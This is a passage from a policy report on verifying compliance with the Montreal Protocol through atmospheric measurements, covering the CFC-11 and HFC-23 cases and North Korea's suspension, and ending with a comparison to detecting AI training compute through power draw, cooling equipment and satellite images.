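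Brazil was more concerned about long-term funding. The Fund's support for running costs lasts at most five years, and the Executive Committee has yet to decide what happens afterwards. Researchers need at least that long to distinguish a trend in emissions from the effects of weather, so a station that closed when this support ended would have only just begun to produce useful data. In 2024 the Ozone Secretariat suggested the Global Environment Facility, which supports several other environmental treaties, as another possible partner.

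The case for going ahead rests largely on the illegal production of CFC-11. In *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky* (2025), Doniger, Fralick and Kaur, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argue that without the network this production might have gone undetected, or would at least have been extremely difficult to locate. The Fund's $11.05 million for monitoring is equivalent to only 1.6 per cent of its budget for 2027–2029.

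Better coverage would also benefit honest governments. If India's plants do destroy nearly all their HFC-23, a nearby station could provide evidence of it. Air measurements can also show that a country is overstating its emissions, as they did for the United Kingdom's HFC-134a.

The Fund's offer still stands despite the failure in Kigali because the Executive Committee had already approved it, so Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam can still apply. But the money for evaluating sites covered only 2026. Pilots in those three countries would also leave southern Asia and the Middle East without one. Bangladesh could host the southern Asian station if India declines, but India's HCFC-22 plants are mostly in the west and south of the country, more than 1,000 kilometres away.

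## What measurements cannot show about compliance

Even with a station downwind of every factory, scientists would measure only what escapes into the air, but the Protocol limits production and consumption. An investigator who detects a plume of CFC-11 still has to show that the gas was newly produced, that the treaty forbids producing it for its intended use, and that it came from a particular country. Showing all this would not establish whether that country's government was at fault.

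### From a plume to a breach

Production is hard to estimate from emissions, even when scientists agree that a violation took place. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* cites the 2022 Scientific Assessment's estimate that the CFC-11 episode added between 146,000 and 1,320,000 tonnes to the bank of gas held in insulating foam. Three years after the discovery, EIA (2021) told the parties that the exact scale of the emissions and the size of the bank were still unknown.

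Newly made gas can also be lawful, as HFCs usually are, and some gases are not on the treaty's list. One of these is PFC-318, which is released when the raw materials for Teflon are made and warms the climate 10,200 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Its emissions have almost tripled since the early 2000s, to 2,320 tonnes in 2020, but they do not put any party in breach of the treaty.

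The treaty subtracts the amount of a substance a country destroys from the amount it produces. A country that makes 50 tonnes of CFC-11 and destroys 50 tonnes from old foam in the same year therefore has a calculated production of zero, although a nearby station might detect emissions from the factory.

The responsible country is easiest to identify when the whole emitting region lies within one country, as eastern China does. But gas may escape far from where it was made. If a foam maker buys CFC-11 from a secret plant abroad, most of the early emissions may occur at the foam factory. The importing country has exceeded its consumption limit and the exporting country its production limit, but no one could locate the plant from readings taken downwind of the foam factory.

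To conclude that a country breached the treaty, an analyst must judge that the gas is new, that making it was forbidden and that it was made in that country. An analyst who is 90 per cent sure of each can be only 73 per cent sure of the breach, if the three judgements are independent.

Under the Protocol, each party "shall ensure" that its production and consumption stay within the limits. An illegal factory can therefore put a country in breach without any official knowing. Air measurements cannot show whether the government hid the factory, tolerated it or did not know about it. In Shandong, the evidence that officials knew about illegal CFC-11 came from an enforcement case and an article in a trade journal.

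### One gas from four sources

Suppose measurements show a developed country emitting 500 tonnes a year of HCFC-142b. Foam makers used this gas before the phase-out, and chemical plants still turn it into plastic for batteries. The molecules are the same whatever their origin, so investigators need other evidence to identify the source.

| Source | Likely pattern of emissions | Evidence to look for | Lawful? |
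|---|---|---|---|
| Old foam | Spread across towns, changing slowly | Age and contents of foam in buildings and waste | Yes |
| Feedstock loss | Concentrated at a declared chemical plant | Plant records, measurements at vents | Usually |
| Undeclared production | Near the factory and wherever customers use the gas | Raw materials and by-products in the air, inspection | No |
| Smuggled gas | Wherever customers use it | Customs records, tests of cylinders and new products | No |

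Testing products is the most direct way to distinguish old foam from new use. A laboratory crushes a piece of foam in a sealed container and analyses the gas that comes out. If a panel made last month contains HCFC-142b, someone is still using the gas. But the manufacturer may have bought it lawfully, because the treaty does not count recycled gas as production. The test also does not show which factory made the gas or whether it crossed a border. Investigators need invoices and customs records to find that out, and they have to test cylinders in case the labels are false.

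An inspector at a chemical plant can compare what went in with what came out. It takes 100.5 tonnes of HCFC-142b to make 64 tonnes of vinylidene fluoride, the building block of the battery plastic, so a plant that bought 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-142b could make at most 6,370 tonnes of vinylidene fluoride. If it made only 6,000, about 580 tonnes of HCFC-142b would be unaccounted for. All of it might have leaked, which would be enough to explain the measured emissions, but some might instead have become waste, stayed in a tank or gone to a dealer.

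Other gases in the same plume can suggest that CFC-11 is coming from a factory before anyone inspects it. Old foam releases CFC-11 but not carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, carbon tetrachloride emissions from eastern China rose from 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to 10,900 in 2014–2017, then fell to 6,200 in 2018–2019. The size of the increase is also consistent with new CFC-11 production. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimated that 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of new CFC-11 a year would explain the rise in CFC-11 emissions, and making that much could release up to 6,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride.

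CFC-12 is a less reliable sign of new CFC-11 production, because a producer who wants only CFC-11 can avoid making much CFC-12. Old refrigerators can also release the two together, because they contain CFC-11 in the insulation and CFC-12 in the pipes. In eastern China, CFC-12 emissions stayed near 3,000 tonnes a year until 2016, while CFC-11 emissions rose. An investigator who waited for a matching rise in CFC-12 would have missed the new production.

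Smuggled gas leaves no such trail in the country that uses it, since the factory is elsewhere.

### The smallest breach that scientists could detect

The rise in CFC-11 emissions announced in 2018, 13,000 tonnes a year, had a small effect on the concentration:

13,000 ÷ 24,300 tonnes per ppt ≈ 0.53 ppt a year

0.53 ÷ 230 ppt ≈ 0.23 per cent a year

Averaging reduces instrument noise so much that the main obstacle is changing winds in the stratosphere, which typically shift a year's estimate by 6,000 tonnes, or 0.25 ppt.

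To estimate a detection limit, suppose that the winds cause an error of 6,000 tonnes in each year's emissions and that sampling causes another 3,000. If these errors are independent, the combined error is √(6,000² + 3,000²), or about 6,700 tonnes. Scientists compare the average for *n* suspicious years with the average for the ten years before. By the common rule of two standard errors, they can recognise a rise if it is larger than:

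2 × 6,700 × √(1/*n* + 1/10)

| Years of extra emissions | Smallest detectable rise (tonnes a year) | Equivalent in ppt a year | Total extra emissions by then (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,100 | 0.58 | 14,100 |
| 2 | 10,400 | 0.43 | 20,800 |
| 3 | 8,800 | 0.36 | 26,500 |
| 5 | 7,300 | 0.30 | 36,700 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 0.25 | 60,000 |

By this rule, a rise of 13,000 tonnes would become clear only after two years, and a rise of 5,000 tonnes would take more than 25 years. A rise of less than 4,200 tonnes would never become clear, because the average for the earlier decade is uncertain.

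The formula overstates the limit for longer periods because the effects of the winds partly cancel over a few years instead of behaving like random errors. If they cancelled completely, the limit after five years would be 3,300 tonnes, so the true limit is probably between that and 7,300 tonnes. A drifting calibration scale could hide several thousand tonnes more, or falsely indicate emissions of that size.

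Undetected emissions of 5,000 tonnes a year could come from a substantial industry. Between 25 and 45 per cent of new gas escapes early, so if the emissions were all early losses, factories would be making 11,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year. The damage to the ozone layer would still be limited. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that every million tonnes of CFC-11 emitted delays global recovery by three years. Ten years of emissions at this rate would delay it by about two months, and gas left in the foam would add to that later. Global measurements are good enough to detect violations that would seriously harm the ozone layer, but not to enforce a limit of zero.

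A violation that grew slowly would be even harder to notice. In the earlier example of a bank of one million tonnes, leakage fell from 40,000 to 32,600 tonnes a year in five years. If annual emissions from secret production rose by about 1,500 tonnes each year over the same period, total emissions would stay level. Analysts would suspect something only if they knew how fast leakage should have fallen.

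Emissions are much easier to detect at stations near the source. At Gosan, individual plumes in 2013–2017 raised the CFC-11 concentration by as much as 50 to 70 ppt, about a hundred times the effect of a year's extra emissions on the global average. Similar measurements can show that a phase-out is working. The peaks at Mace Head shrank from around 80 ppt in the early 1990s to around 10 ppt in 1995, the year before the ban in developed countries.

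Measurements still cannot detect very small breaches even there. In the earlier two-region example, a thousand tonnes a year from the north raised a reading by 0.8 ppt, so ten tonnes would add only 0.008 ppt. Yet ten tonnes above the limit could be a large excess for an island state.

### Why detection took five years

CFC-11 emissions began to rise in 2013, and scientists announced the rise in May 2018. The production behind the rise had probably started earlier, because most newly made CFC-11 stays in foam at first. Researchers needed several years of readings to distinguish the rise from the effects of the winds, and more time for analysis and peer review. They took another year to trace part of the rise to eastern China.

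Measurements closer to the source might have given an earlier warning. China's station at Shangdianzi, near Beijing, recorded CFC-11 plumes from 2007, but local contamination made its data unusable from mid-2011.

The treaty's own review took even longer. In November 2018 the parties asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for a full report by their 2020 meeting. The Panel waited for two new papers and delivered the report in early 2021, after emissions had fallen.

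Scientists confirmed the 2019 fall more quickly than the original rise because the fall was larger and they were already watching for a change. They submitted their papers in 2020, and journals published them in February 2021. Under the present system, a well-supported global result probably takes at least about two years.

### Unmeasured gases and natural sources

The Protocol controls nearly 100 ozone-depleting substances and 18 HFCs. AGAGE measures more than 50 gases, including some that the treaty does not control, so many controlled substances have no regular record. Industry has never made most of these in large amounts, which makes the gap less serious. But HCFC-123 had been in use for decades before 2025, when Western's team published the first estimate of its global emissions based on air measurements. If a company started making an obscure controlled gas, the production might go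 unnoticed until chemists looked for the gas.

Methyl bromide, a pesticide that depletes ozone, also comes from the oceans, salt marshes, burning vegetation and some crops. It lasts less than a year in the atmosphere, where its concentration is between 6 and 7 ppt. Natural processes remove more than 100,000 tonnes a year, and mostly natural sources replace it. If farmers illegally used enough to release another 1,000 tonnes a year, the global average would settle only about 0.05 ppt higher, a difference that changes in fires or the ocean could easily hide.

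A monitoring station near farms might detect methyl bromide from fumigation, but it would not show whether the use was lawful. The treaty exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine and for treating goods shortly before export, so the gas could come from lawful treatment of timber at a port or from a strawberry field fumigated in violation of the treaty.

### What only the reports contain

Most feedstock never reaches the air, so atmospheric measurements cannot show how much of it countries make. Of the 713,536 tonnes of HCFC-22 produced as feedstock in 2020, factories used about 97 per cent to make the raw materials for Teflon and similar plastics, according to *More to offer from the Montreal protocol*. Countries' own reports show how large that industry is, and therefore how much gas dealers could divert.

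Reports also help scientists interpret measured emissions. Plants that emit 14,000 tonnes of HFC-23 could have generated 15,000 tonnes and destroyed little of it, or generated 140,000 tonnes and destroyed 90 per cent. Scientists can tell these cases apart only because the parties report how much HFC-23 is generated. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel puts that amount at 23,809 tonnes for 2024.

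Air measurements cannot distinguish imported refrigerant from the local product once it leaks. Licences and customs returns can show who sold it and which other countries bought from the same exporter. Officials need this information if a cylinder has a false label. Air monitoring also cannot detect stored gas until it leaks, so if a company has 500 tonnes in its tanks, trade and production records may be the only evidence of it. A government that exceeds its limit can explain that the extra gas is awaiting destruction or conversion into another chemical, and inspectors can check whether the tanks are full.

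Governments also declare some uses in advance. If a country has no workable substitute for methyl bromide on a particular crop, it can ask the parties for a critical-use exemption, stating how much it needs and why. The parties can reduce or refuse the request before anyone releases the gas.

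## What weight atmospheric evidence carries in treaty decisions

The Protocol's rules allow a government to use air measurements as evidence against another government, but the parties have mostly responded to such measurements by asking for more research. The formal cases before the Implementation Committee in 2025 started instead from figures the countries themselves had reported.

### Who can start a case

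Under the non-compliance procedure in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), a party with doubts about another party can write to the Secretariat, but it must supply "corroborating information". The accused government normally has three months to reply, and the Committee must receive the file within six months.

If the Secretariat notices possible non-compliance while preparing its report on the parties' data, it can also ask the government concerned for an explanation. It informs the Committee if the government doesn't answer within three months or if diplomatic contacts fail to settle the matter. A government can report itself if it has tried in good faith to comply and failed. The Meeting of the Parties can ask the Committee for recommendations on possible non-compliance.

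Scientists, the treaty's expert panels and campaign groups cannot start a case. But a party could attach a published study to its complaint, because the procedure does not define corroborating information. The Committee may also consider "any other information received and forwarded by the Secretariat" about compliance, which is broad enough to include an emissions estimate. It is less clear whether the Secretariat could open a case because of a scientific paper. Its power covers what its staff learn while preparing their report, and a government could object that reading a journal article is not part of compiling the parties' returns.

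The Committee has to identify the facts "as best it can", and no rule sets how certain it must be. It seeks an "amicable solution" and makes recommendations, which the Meeting of the Parties can adopt or ignore.

According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025), before the Committee met in Nairobi that autumn, the Secretariat had identified 16 parties whose reported production or consumption was above their limits, with no permitted use to explain the excess. None of the cases on the agenda came from one party accusing another or relied on atmospheric measurements. Two days after the meeting closed on 1 November, the expert panels told the Meeting of the Parties, also in Nairobi, that about 10,000 tonnes a year of HFC-23 emissions were unexplained, a subject that had not been on the Committee's agenda.

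### Two decisions on CFC-11

The parties first responded to the unexpected CFC-11 emissions in November 2018, when they expressed "serious concern" in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3* and asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for a report. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* reports that the draft decision also called on all countries to enforce the ban and report any non-compliance to the Secretariat. The Panel had said that the rise in emissions suggested new production, but had not named a country.

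By the next meeting, in November 2019, scientists had traced much of the rise to eastern China, and the Chinese government had acknowledged some illegal production. The parties still named no country. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*, they requested an explanation from "any party that becomes aware of information on CFC-11 emissions" indicating that it had exceeded its limits. The parties thus accepted that emissions can be evidence of a production breach, but left each government to judge its own case.

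The rest of the decision is similarly general. The parties reminded one another to correct their Article 7 reports if new data became available, and encouraged governments to report "fully proved cases of illegal trade". They also asked the Scientific Assessment Panel to explore ways of alerting them to early signs of unexpected emissions, and invited governments to share any CFC-11 measurements they had.

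The Multilateral Fund had helped pay for China's CFC phase-out, so its Executive Committee had its own reason to ask whether China had kept its agreements with the Fund. The committee sent the parties a paper on monitoring, verification, licensing and quotas, which the parties noted in the 2019 decision. The decision does not mention any breach of an agreement with the Fund or any demand for repayment. China submitted an account of its own controls, the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the Secretariat circulated for information a week before the meeting.

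The Implementation Committee discussed the problem in general terms, and its report on a 2019 meeting included possible ways to deal with illegal production and trade. The affair appears to have ended without a formal finding of non-compliance against China. In November 2025 the Committee was following up on three plans to return to compliance, from North Korea, Kazakhstan and Libya.

Scientific uncertainty only partly explains why nobody brought a case. A government could have based a complaint on the illegal production that officials in Shandong documented in 2015 and used the air measurements to argue that the problem was much larger.

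The parties had good reasons for restraint, however. China was already inspecting factories, and a formal accusation might have made the Chinese government more defensive without stopping the production any sooner. But because of this restraint, the parties never established what evidence would be enough, so they had no precedent to follow when a similar discrepancy arose over HFC-23.

### What "practicable" means

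The legal test for CFC-11 was simple because the limit was zero. The Kigali Amendment sets a vaguer standard for HFC-23. Article 2J requires each party to ensure that every plant making HCFCs or HFCs destroys its HFC-23 emissions "to the extent practicable", using a technology the parties have approved.

Suppose a plant makes 20,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in a year and generates 500 tonnes of HFC-23. Its incinerator breaks down for ten weeks, and the plant vents about 100 tonnes. The government could argue that the operator repaired the incinerator as fast as it could. A critic could reply that the plant should have had a storage tank or stopped production. The treaty does not settle the argument. The Multilateral Fund limits emissions from its own projects to 0.1 per cent of HCFC-22 production. Under that limit, the plant could emit 20 tonnes and would clearly have exceeded it by about 80.

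The parties agreed in 2016 that the Fund should pay developing countries' costs of reducing HFC-23 emissions. At the 2025 meeting, one delegate complained that most of these countries had not yet received any funding for this. A government that has received none could argue that destruction is not practicable until the money arrives.

China would find it difficult to argue that destroying most of its HFC-23 was impracticable. IGSD (2024), an environmental policy institute, reports that in 2015 the government ordered companies building HCFC-22 plants to install equipment for treating HFC-23, and prohibited them from releasing the gas directly. It also subsidised destruction until 2019, when it paid 1 yuan per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 11,700 yuan per tonne of HFC-23. China's own figures for 2023 imply that its plants kept about 95 per cent of their HFC-23 out of the air, so the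 dispute would be about whether they had really done so.

The wording of Article 2J also makes air measurements harder to rely on. The duty applies to each plant, but the stations in South Korea and Japan can only provide estimates for a region with many plants. Those estimates may also include HFC-23 from sources Article 2J does not cover, such as refrigeration. The duty has bound China only since 15 September 2021, when its ratification took effect, so the record emissions of 2018 and 2019 did not breach it.

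### The dispute over eastern China

The parties have adopted a decision on HFC-23 every year since 2023, when they asked both expert panels for reports. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/3* of 2024, they noted "with concern" that measured concentrations were still well above the levels expected from countries' reports. They also recalled the duty to destroy the gas and asked the panels to update their work.

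In November 2025, Canada, the European Union, Norway and Switzerland proposed a more pointed decision, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). Under the proposal, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel would present HCFC-22 production and HFC-23 generation by country or region, alongside atmospheric measurements for the same places. The Panel would also show, as far as possible, each country or region's share of the global total. Governments would consider monitoring individual sites with high emissions.

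During the negotiations, one delegation proposed asking for more detail on the discrepancy "in Eastern China that began around 2015", the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. Delegates argued over whether a decision should mention a specific region, and removed the words on the final day. In the adopted text, the parties asked for "additional analysis of the discrepancy" without naming a location. They also invited governments to report voluntarily how much HFC-23 their plants had generated, captured, destroyed and stored in 2025.

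The Chinese delegation described its work with scientists to find the sources and asked what more it could do. It also asked why other countries were not investigating their own emissions and why the United States was slow to publish its data. The American delegate replied with preliminary figures for 2018–2021. Air measurements indicated emissions of about 400 tonnes a year, compared with 310 tonnes reported by specific factories. The difference was within the margin of error.

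China was right that other countries had faced less scrutiny, but there were strong reasons to single out its eastern provinces. The Scientific Assessment Panel estimated that they accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of the unexplained emissions, and China generated 79 per cent of the HFC-23 that parties reported in 2023. The Panel could still study the region after the words were deleted. But because decisions are adopted by consensus, keeping the words would have meant that China consented to a decision locating the discrepancy on its territory, which another party could later have cited in a complaint.

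The parties returned to the subject in Kigali in November 2026. They adopted a decision that encourages governments to voluntarily share emissions data derived from observations, and any related analysis of the amount of HFC-23 that plants generate and emit. They also asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for further work, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The parties had already made much the same request about CFC-11 in 2019.

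### North Korea and the authority of reported figures

At the same 2025 meeting where they would not name eastern China, the parties suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other parties, the first time they had imposed such a measure. The evidence was North Korea's own Article 7 reports. The Committee compared them with the limits in the country's 2020 plan for returning to compliance and, for 2024, with the treaty's limits. The figures below are in tonnes weighted by ozone depletion potential.

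| Year | Production reported | Production allowed | Consumption reported | Consumption allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.81 | 24.80 | 58.03 | 58.00 |
| 2023 | 24.77 | 0 | 57.76 | 33.20 |
| 2024 | 21.61 | 17.9 | 51.43 | 50.7 |

If the gas was all HCFC-22, North Korea exceeded its 2021 production limit by about 180 kilograms, too little for any monitoring network to detect. In 2024, the parties formally recorded their concern about the 2021 figures. The excess for 2023 was far larger, about 450 tonnes of HCFC-22.

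The Committee did not need to prove how much gas North Korea had made, because the government had reported it. North Korean representatives told the Secretariat in March 2024 that the 2021 figures contained a calculation error, but the government never filed a correction. In July 2025 its representative told the Committee that the country had received none of the technical and financial help its plan depended on. The Committee asked for a revised plan by September, did not receive one, and recommended the suspension. The Meeting of the Parties agreed with little discussion and with no North Korean delegate present.

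Reported figures therefore carry great weight when they show a breach, and they are hard to change. Armenia, for instance, asked to raise its HFC baseline by 56 per cent on the basis of a national survey. It supplied one importer's invoices for about 33 tonnes and some sales figures from an online marketplace. Several members of the Committee sympathised, but the Committee found this insufficient and suggested that Armenia might ask for independent verification instead. The existing baseline stands in the meantime.

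A government that honestly reports exceeding its limit gives the Committee all the evidence it needs. It might have avoided a case by falsely reporting zero. The Committee is usually lenient with countries that cooperate, which may offset this apparent reward for concealment. Israel reported consuming 4.33 weighted tonnes of HCFCs in 2024 against a limit of 1.60 and explained that the war had increased its needs. The Committee asked it only for a plan. In North Korea's case, the Committee probably gave as much weight to the country's silence as to its figures.

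Politics could also explain the contrast with China. North Korea is isolated and trades little, whereas China makes most of the world's HCFC-22 and many delegations value its cooperation. These two examples alone cannot show whether China avoided a formal case because of its influence or because the evidence was atmospheric. A large atmospheric discrepancy in a small country would be a better test, but no such case has come before the parties.

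### Giving measurements a formal role

Some proposals since 2018 would link atmospheric findings more closely to the compliance procedure. In 2019, the parties asked the Scientific Assessment Panel to explore an early-warning system, which would shorten the time between a measurement and a response. In 2025, Canada and its partners proposed comparing each government's figures with the measurements for its territory. One member of the Implementation Committee suggested that the Committee be told early about problems that first appear in reports to the Multilateral Fund. *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, by the campaign group EIA, calls for more transparency from the chemical industry.

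Monitoring at factory fences would help connect regional estimates with individual plants. A member of the Scientific Assessment Panel told delegates that only about 20 suitable instruments existed worldwide and 15 were already in use for global estimates. Staff could instead collect air samples in flasks at the fence, but they would need to take at least one a day and have a laboratory to analyse them.

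None of these measures would oblige anyone to open a case. A stronger rule could use the existing procedure by requiring the Secretariat to ask a government for an explanation if the Scientific Assessment Panel found a large, well-supported discrepancy. If the Secretariat got no satisfactory answer within three months, it would inform the Committee. The finding would lead to an inquiry, but the Committee would still need other evidence before it recommended a penalty.

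A suitable threshold could answer much of critics' likely objection that emissions estimates are too uncertain. The Panel could, for example, act only if estimated emissions exceeded the reported figure by more than twice the margin of error. Eastern China emitted an estimated 5,600 ± 700 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, so subtracting twice the margin of error leaves 4,200 tonnes. Subtracting another 2,500 tonnes, the highest estimate for all other known sources worldwide, still leaves 1,700 tonnes. China reported 902 tonnes for the entire country. The same test would not have flagged north-western Europe's HFC emissions in 2023, because the discrepancy there was less than twice the margin of error.

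The test works less well for CFC-11, because parties do not report emissions of it and the Panel would have to rely on disputed estimates of leakage from old foam.

Unequal coverage is a more serious problem. The rule would apply mainly to countries near existing stations, such as China, while India's reports of zero HFC-23 emissions would go unchecked. That would be unfair if the rule led to penalties, but it is a weaker objection to asking a country for an explanation when the evidence is good. The rule could also make coverage worse, because governments might refuse to host instruments whose data could lead to a case against them. India and Saudi Arabia already insist that new stations must not be used for enforcement. This risk is probably the best argument for moving slowly until more stations are running.

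Sovereignty is a weaker objection to the rule itself. The Committee would still need a country's invitation to gather information there, and a government has no right to stop its neighbours from measuring the air that reaches them. A government could reasonably ask to see the data and the model before answering, and to have another group repeat the calculation.

Defenders of the present approach can point to CFC-11, where publicity and quiet pressure were followed by inspections and a rapid fall in emissions, without a formal case. The same approach has worked more slowly with HFC-23. Measured emissions have fallen since 2019, but after four annual decisions the gap between measured and reported emissions remains large, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that some delegates fear lasting damage to trust among the parties. The difference may be that China could blame criminals for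 the CFC-11. Much of the unexplained HFC-23 probably comes from licensed plants whose performance the government has vouched for, so admitting the problem would be more embarrassing.

Any new rule would almost certainly need China's agreement, because the parties work by consensus. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, when the parties were deadlocked in July 2026 over a vacant seat on the Implementation Committee, the head of the Secretariat hoped they could avoid a vote because it would have been the first in the Protocol's history. But the existing procedure allows a single government to submit the published estimates for eastern China as corroborating information, and the Committee would then have to consider them.

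## Whether AI development leaves a physical signal that cannot be hidden

Illegal production of CFC-11 was detectable because some of the gas nearly always escapes, it spreads worldwide and lasts for decades, it has few sources apart from old foam, and scientists can measure it without the emitting country's consent.

Governments that agreed to limit AI would also need to check each other's compliance. No treaty yet limits how much computation a country may use to develop AI, but researchers have proposed several, mainly because they fear that advanced systems could escape human control or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Most proposals cover training, in which computers repeatedly adjust an AI model's internal numbers as it processes huge amounts of data. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals (a GPU is the type of chip that does most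 AI computing). Four would ban training runs above a fixed number of arithmetic operations, from 10²⁴ in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the loosest.

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how easily outsiders could track each. Data and algorithms take up almost no space. Electricity requires large installations but has many other uses. High-end AI chips have few other uses, and developers usually gather thousands of them in one building. The table compares the traces these inputs leave with those of CFC-11.

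| Signal | Hard to avoid producing | Spreads and lasts | Few look-alikes | Measurable without consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 in the air | Yes | Yes, for decades | Mostly | Yes |
| Electricity demand | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
| Waste heat | Yes | No | Only at large sites | Partly, by satellite |
| Buildings in satellite images | Mostly | No, but old images survive | Only at large sites | Yes |
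| Chip production and shipments | Yes | Chips last for years but stay where their owners put them | Yes | Partly, from company records |

### Electricity demand

Running an AI chip takes power for the chip and for the processors, memory and network equipment around it. At about 1.4 kilowatts per installed chip, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts and 10,000 draw 14 megawatts. Newer chips do more computing per kilowatt, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that could do the same work. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Those in the last two rows come from its *Google Omaha*.

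| Data centre | Power for computing equipment (MW) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Omaha, Nebraska (Google), 2026 | 237 | 199,000 | 1.19 |
| Omaha, projected for 2028 | 395 | 904,000 | 0.44 |

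Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 per cent to the power draw. At the ratios for 2026, 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 97 to 190 megawatts at full load, and 10,000 would draw 10 to 19 megawatts. The older figure of 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or 140 megawatts for 100,000, is still within that range. At the ratio projected for Omaha in 2028, 10,000 would need only 5 to 7 megawatts.

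Working backwards from power use to the number of chips is less precise. Suppose a utility's records show a data centre using 14 megawatts on average. AI data centres typically run at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, so this one might draw 17.5 to 23 megawatts at full load, enough for 9,000 to 24,000 H100-equivalents.

The analyst would first have to know that the building was an AI data centre. A data centre's electricity demand is nearly constant day and night, but so is that of smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. They also cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds draw more than 10 megawatts, though the estimate probably missed many in China. A 140-megawatt load would stand out in most places, but a 14-megawatt load looks like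 that of an ordinary factory.

Outsiders also need a utility's cooperation to see its records, and a government hiding a data centre would refuse access. An operator with its own gas turbines might not appear in those records.

A 14-megawatt site can still do a lot of training. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, 10,000 chips take 146 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a US executive order temporarily required companies to report models trained with more than this. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes and lists the cooling equipment an outsider would see, using cooling data mostly from Koopmanschap and Barten.

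| H100-equivalents | Power at 1.4 kW each | Operations in 146 days | Visible cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 10²⁷ | Long rows of chillers or cooling towers |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 10²⁶ | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 10²⁵ | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 140 kW | 10²⁴ | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container |

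The strictest proposed limit is therefore within reach of someone with one shipping container and five months.

### Waste heat and satellite images

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which operators have to remove. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using infrared satellites to look for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day. But the heat disperses quickly, so a day after an operator switches off the chips, nobody can measure how long they ran, whereas CFC-11 from a factory that closed years ago is still in the air.

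The cooling equipment is more useful as evidence because it stays in place and is usually outdoors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the chillers of large data centres as hard to hide. Much as chemists return to the stored air from Cape Grim, analysts can also return to old satellite photographs to find out when builders cleared the land and finished the roof.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts estimate a site's capacity. They recognise an AI data centre by its cooling units, its rows of backup generators and its electrical substation. They then count the cooling units and fans in images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better, and convert them into cooling capacity with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. The remaining steps are:

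Computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = computing power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and other equipment)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. For servers not based on Nvidia chips, Epoch uses 1.74 for the second overhead. A site of such servers with 174 megawatts of computing power therefore has 100 megawatts for the chips themselves, which is enough for about 100,000 chips if each uses 1 kilowatt.

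At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch's analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity implied by the water flow in a permit document. Epoch estimates that 80 per cent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For the site with 100,000 chips, that means a range of 71,000 to 140,000, even if the analysts have identified the chip correctly. Where Epoch had other evidence of a site's power, the model gave 77 to 118 per cent of the reference value. The analysts had adjusted the model to fit some of the same data, so this agreement is weaker evidence of its accuracy than an independent test would be.

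Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Analysts can also miss capacity altogether. Amazon's standard data centres, for example, can each house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. A government accused on the basis of such images could reasonably ask for those details so that another group could repeat the work.

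By 3 December 2026 Epoch's database covered about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. That is a lot for a private group, but it is little evidence that secret sites could be found, because Epoch learns of many data centres from company announcements and news reports. Most of its sites are in the United States, although Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei data centre in China. Epoch checks its estimates against permits, and where these are not public, analysts rely more on the images.

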